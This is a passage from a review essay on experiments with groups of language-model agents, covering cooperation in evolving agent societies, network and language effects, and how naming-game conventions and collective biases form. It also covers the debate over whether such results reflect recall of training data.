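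It is also unclear how much the villagers imitated each other. They could see who was doing well, but nothing made them copy that villager's strategy. The researchers also did not remove punishment from the language models' villages. Their evidence that cooperation fades without punishment comes from a separate simulation with simple programmed agents.

### Languages and networks

Copied strategies may also evolve differently depending on the language they are written in. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) followed 50 GPT-4o agents over 100 generations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents' strategies were short texts that spread and mutated, written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but Hindi populations drifted towards defection and French ones fluctuated the most.

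The same model played the same game in each language, so selection alone doesn't explain the contrast. GPT-4o may read or rewrite strategies differently in each language. Language can also affect cooperation without selection. In a ten-round public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), agents tended to cooperate more at first in English than in Vietnamese, and cooperation in Vietnamese often fell steeply in the first few rounds.

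Cooperation in the GPT-4o populations also varied with who played whom. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other, or when all connections ran through one agent.

Other network experiments have produced differing results. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) reports that language models cooperated more when the whole population mixed freely than in fixed networks, whereas people did the opposite. In *NetworkGames* (2025), where each agent had a prompted personality, the long-range links of "small-world" networks made cooperation less stable because defection spread along them. These studies used different models and prompts, and only some let strategies evolve, so they don't yet support a general rule about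 which networks favour cooperation.

### Competition between groups

According to one theory, repeated encounters and rivalry between groups together sustain human cooperation, but neither does so reliably alone. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with three small open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six copies of a model either played each other as individuals or were split into two teams of three, where they played only rivals or both teammates and rivals.

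| Model | Individuals, % cooperating | Rivals only, % | Teammates and rivals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Qwen and Phi cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. But the prompt also changed the agents' goal, from the highest personal score to the highest group score, and then to both. For an agent whose goal is a high team score, a match against a teammate is no longer a social dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns the team 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects.

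In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. If Phi treated rivals as before and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88 per cent of the time would account for its entire increase in cooperation. Tonini and Galke find that most of the extra cooperation took place within teams.

Qwen and Phi also cooperated more in the first round, when they didn't know which team their opponent belonged to. Tonini and Galke take this as support for the theory, but the agents had a reason to treat strangers differently, since an unknown opponent could be a teammate in the combined condition and was always a rival in the rivals-only condition. Each agent revised its own plan every five rounds, but strategies didn't spread between agents. The goal in the prompt is therefore a simpler explanation than group competition for much of the increase.

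## Naming conventions and the objection that models learned them in training

Most of the experiments so far tested whether agents would give something up for the group, but the naming game requires no sacrifice. Two players earn points by choosing the same name, and the only difficulty is that many names would work equally well, as with the two friends deciding where to eat. Researchers have used the game since the 1990s to study how a group can arrive at a convention without a leader or a vote. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language models play it. Their results started a dispute about what such experiments can show when the models' training data probably includes descriptions of similar games.

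### The first few games

Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, which appeared in a new order every time. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw only its own last five games. The prompt described 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", each trying to maximise its own points. It did not mention a group or a change of partners.

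The prompt also told the models to think step by step, but they could not write out their reasoning before choosing, because they had to answer before giving a reason and the program cut off their output after six tokens (words or parts of words).

A simpler version with only the letters Q and M shows how agreement begins. Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M first 50.8 per cent of the time. When two agents' first choices differed, both lost points. In the next game, agents that had chosen Q switched to M 95 per cent of the time, and agents that had chosen M switched to Q more than 99 per cent of the time. After a match, agents repeated the letter at least 99 per cent of the time.

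These habits cannot produce a shared name by themselves. An agent that follows them always plays whatever its last partner played, so Ann and Bob swap letters and the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Agreement has to come from exceptions to these habits, which appear by the third game. If Ann next plays M against someone who plays Q, she has failed with both letters, and she goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history goes back to M 85 per cent of the time. Across the most likely histories, agents chose M in 56 per cent of their third games, and each M they played added an M to a partner's memory.

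When agents chose from ten letters, three of the four models had a shared name by round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. If a round means as many games as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had played about 30 games by round 15. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

### Collective bias

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups of each model with the letters Q and M. In a separate test, they started with groups that already agreed on one letter and made some agents always play the other. They measured the critical mass, which is how large this committed minority had to be before everyone else switched.

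| Model | Groups that settled on M, of 40 | Minority needed to overturn M, % | Minority needed to overturn Q, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 67 | 46 |

Single agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, so the preference for M in the Llama groups developed through interaction. The researchers call this collective bias. The evidence for it in Claude is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Llama 3's groups split 24 to 16 between F and J, which is well within chance.

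The same team later tested eleven pairs of words on four models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

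To study very large groups, the researchers recorded each model's probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five games, then sampled choices from those probabilities instead of running the model. In small groups, a few lucky matches early on can decide which word wins. In larger groups, the effects of luck average out, and above a certain size every group that agrees settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

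### Committed minorities

The results with committed minorities are consistent with this. Claude's groups had no strong favourite, and five committed agents out of 24 could overturn a convention on either letter. Llama 3's groups always favoured M, and one committed agent out of 48 could switch them back to it from Q. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a memory of three games instead of five. Llama 3.1's groups abandoned Q without any committed agents.

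In a 2018 paper, Damon Centola and colleagues reported a critical mass of about 25 per cent in an experiment with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a similar test with ten names and twelve smaller open models. Its author, Raad Bin Tareaf, could estimate a critical mass for seven of the models. Two tipped at 20 per cent and the other five needed 30 per cent or more, so none matched the human figure.

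### The data leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these groups may only be reproducing their training data. They start from the premise that the data probably included the scientific literature on coordination games.

They then tried to show that models recognise the game. They gave 14 models the rules and asked whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one option, though many did.

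From this, Barrie and Törnberg infer that a model could bring about agreement by acting on what it has learned about how such games go. An observer who sees only the choices could not tell this apart from agents working out a convention among themselves. They think disguising the game would not help much, because a model could still recognise its structure. A completely new game might help, but researchers would first need to know how people behave in it. They acknowledge that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in such games.

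The weakest step in the objection is the inference from recognition to use, because a model that can name a theory when asked has not necessarily used it to pick a letter. Bin Tareaf also asked his models whether they recognised the games they were playing, and their answers did not predict any of their behaviour.

Barrie and Törnberg also object to a rule in the simulation's code that reduces an agent's options to the last matched name, which would make later matches on that name trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game. A stronger defence would have been that their original paper describes showing agents the full list every time, and that Llama 3.1 occasionally switched letters after a match. Other researchers have since found that agents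 reach agreement without any such rule.

### What recall can and cannot explain

The reply's main point about recall is that the models misunderstood the game. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, every model answered one player, every time. Their predictions of convergence were therefore about two players settling on a letter, whereas the literature on the naming game is mostly about populations. GPT-4.1 even advised players to "lock in" the first letter that worked, which would have kept the groups divided because different pairs match on different letters.

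This makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing a known experiment, but they could still have learned a more general lesson. An agent only has to learn that matching is rewarded and that its next partner will probably choose what recent partners chose. If most agents choose this way, agreement usually follows. They could have learned this from game theory or from almost any text about people coordinating, and their choices would look the same either way. As far as agreement itself is concerned, Barrie and Törnberg are right that behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

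Collective bias is harder for them to explain, and they hardly discuss it. No textbook says that M should beat Q. The bias may still come from training, since a model's associations with letters and words must come from somewhere, but inheriting a quirk is different from recalling a result. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions. It too developed a bias, by its second game. However, after a match it repeated the name only 47 or 69 per cent of the time, depending on the name. It had presumably seen the same literature as the finished model, so exposure to that literature was not enough to produce competent play. (The test used invented names, so the comparison with the finished model is inexact.)

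The reply argues that committed minorities would fail if models followed their own recommended strategy of sticking with an established name. This is unconvincing because a sensible player eventually switches when its partners start using another name. The reply also describes the tipping points as matching those in human experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a range from 0 to 67 per cent.

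The Llama 3.1 agents' move away from Q is the best evidence that they weren't recalling a convention from training. Every agent remembered five successes out of five with Q, so an agent following either the textbook or common sense would have played it again. For the same reason, the move is poor evidence that the agents were reasoning.

### Tests that separate recall from adaptation

Researchers can test for recall by changing a game's appearance but keeping its structure. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings and, separately, rewrote the prompt as a narrative and as a list of bullet points. Groups of Llama 3 agents still reached agreement, with a bias. The result therefore doesn't depend on familiar letters or a particular wording, although the models could still have recognised a coordination game. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026)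 takes the same approach to Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. It pairs the textbook version with one that has the same structure but invented content. The other participants are scripted, so it tests single models rather than groups.

Bin Tareaf's naming game shows how easily such tests can mislead. Six of his models had a convention after 50 games, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five with full records, agents matched in all of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, which made the result look like retrieval without negotiation. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 games. They still settled on the same name as before, so a shared preference for that name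 explains much of the agreement. A classic simulation of the naming game, without language models, took a median of 2,076 games.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because a model that recalls how people usually play will then choose differently from one that maximizes its own points. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game by giving responders 40 points, instead of nothing, for refusing a share of 100 points. To maximize their points, responders should have refused any offer below 40, whereas people in the ordinary game tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold correctly, and it was also the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one and it earned fewer points than it could have. Neither recall nor self-interest explains why Qwen3-8B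 accepted every offer, even 10 points when it would have received 40 for refusing.

He also changed the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always better, as in the harmony game. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Last-round defection makes sense in the textbook game but not in this one, so recall of the textbook game is a likely explanation.

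The naming game also had an altered version that rewarded agents for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the formation of conventions, which he takes as a sign of robustness. But if groups kept agreeing when the game no longer rewarded agreement, the result is better evidence that the agents were ignoring the payoffs.

Another approach is to work out what rule the agents follow. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on fixed networks, where each played only with its three neighbours. They used ten letters that showed no detectable bias in 2,000 first choices, and shuffled the list for every decision. They then compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. An agent could pick the letter its recent partners had used most, or the letter that had earned it the most per use.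 The first rule fitted better, whether agents remembered two, five or ten games.

Many of these groups never agreed on a single letter. In networks with tightly connected neighbourhoods, pairs matched about nine times in ten by the end, but different neighbourhoods often kept different letters. More letters stayed in use when agents had longer memories. Adaptation to local experience would produce this pattern, which would be surprising if the agents were reproducing a story that ends in universal agreement. The pattern doesn't show where the agents got their rule for adapting, which is itself a standard model in game theory.

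### Who decides what is at stake

In a November 2026 paper, Anagnou and Salge object that even if recall played no part, the prompt gave the agents a goal. They accept that the shared letter is a norm by their behavioural definition (most authors would call it a convention), at least in groups small enough for different runs to end differently. But the experimenters rewarded matching and told the agents to maximise points, and theorists have long known that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a convention when they have a reason to, but not which conventions they would form without such a reason.

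Experiments on people also specify payoffs, as Anagnou and Salge acknowledge, but researchers already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. They know much less about what AI agents act as if they care about. For example, a purchasing agent may be told to "get a good deal" while its training also makes it helpful to the supplier's agent, and it has no score for weighing the two. The norms that develop among many such agents will depend partly on what Anagnou and Salge call emulated stakes, which are things a model acts as if it cares about because of its training. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes a related criticism of prompts that tell agents to show human biases, because the experiment then tests only whether they follow instructions.

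Anagnou and Salge propose running matched experiments with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after instruction training. If a pattern appears, researchers should apply the paper's tests for a norm, such as removing sanctions. No one has yet carried out all of these steps on a group of language models.

In an experiment by Bito and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge describe, a single model voted in a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer, after its peers had argued for the other option. Five of six models gave in to social pressure, for instance by conforming more when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. No points depended on the choice, so the models seem to have learned some sensitivity to others' judgement in training. But the peers could not respond, so no norm could form.

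Leaving out the payoffs can also make data leakage worse, because the models then have to rely more on their training to fill the gaps. In a study by Takata and colleagues, GPT-4o agents moved around near a bar that could become overcrowded, with no stated reward for going in. Some left the bar "for the collective good". Anagnou and Salge treat this as weak evidence that the agents had a stake of their own, because the El Farol bar problem is well known and the prompt used its name. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the behaviour, but GPT-4o could still have recognised the problem from its structure.
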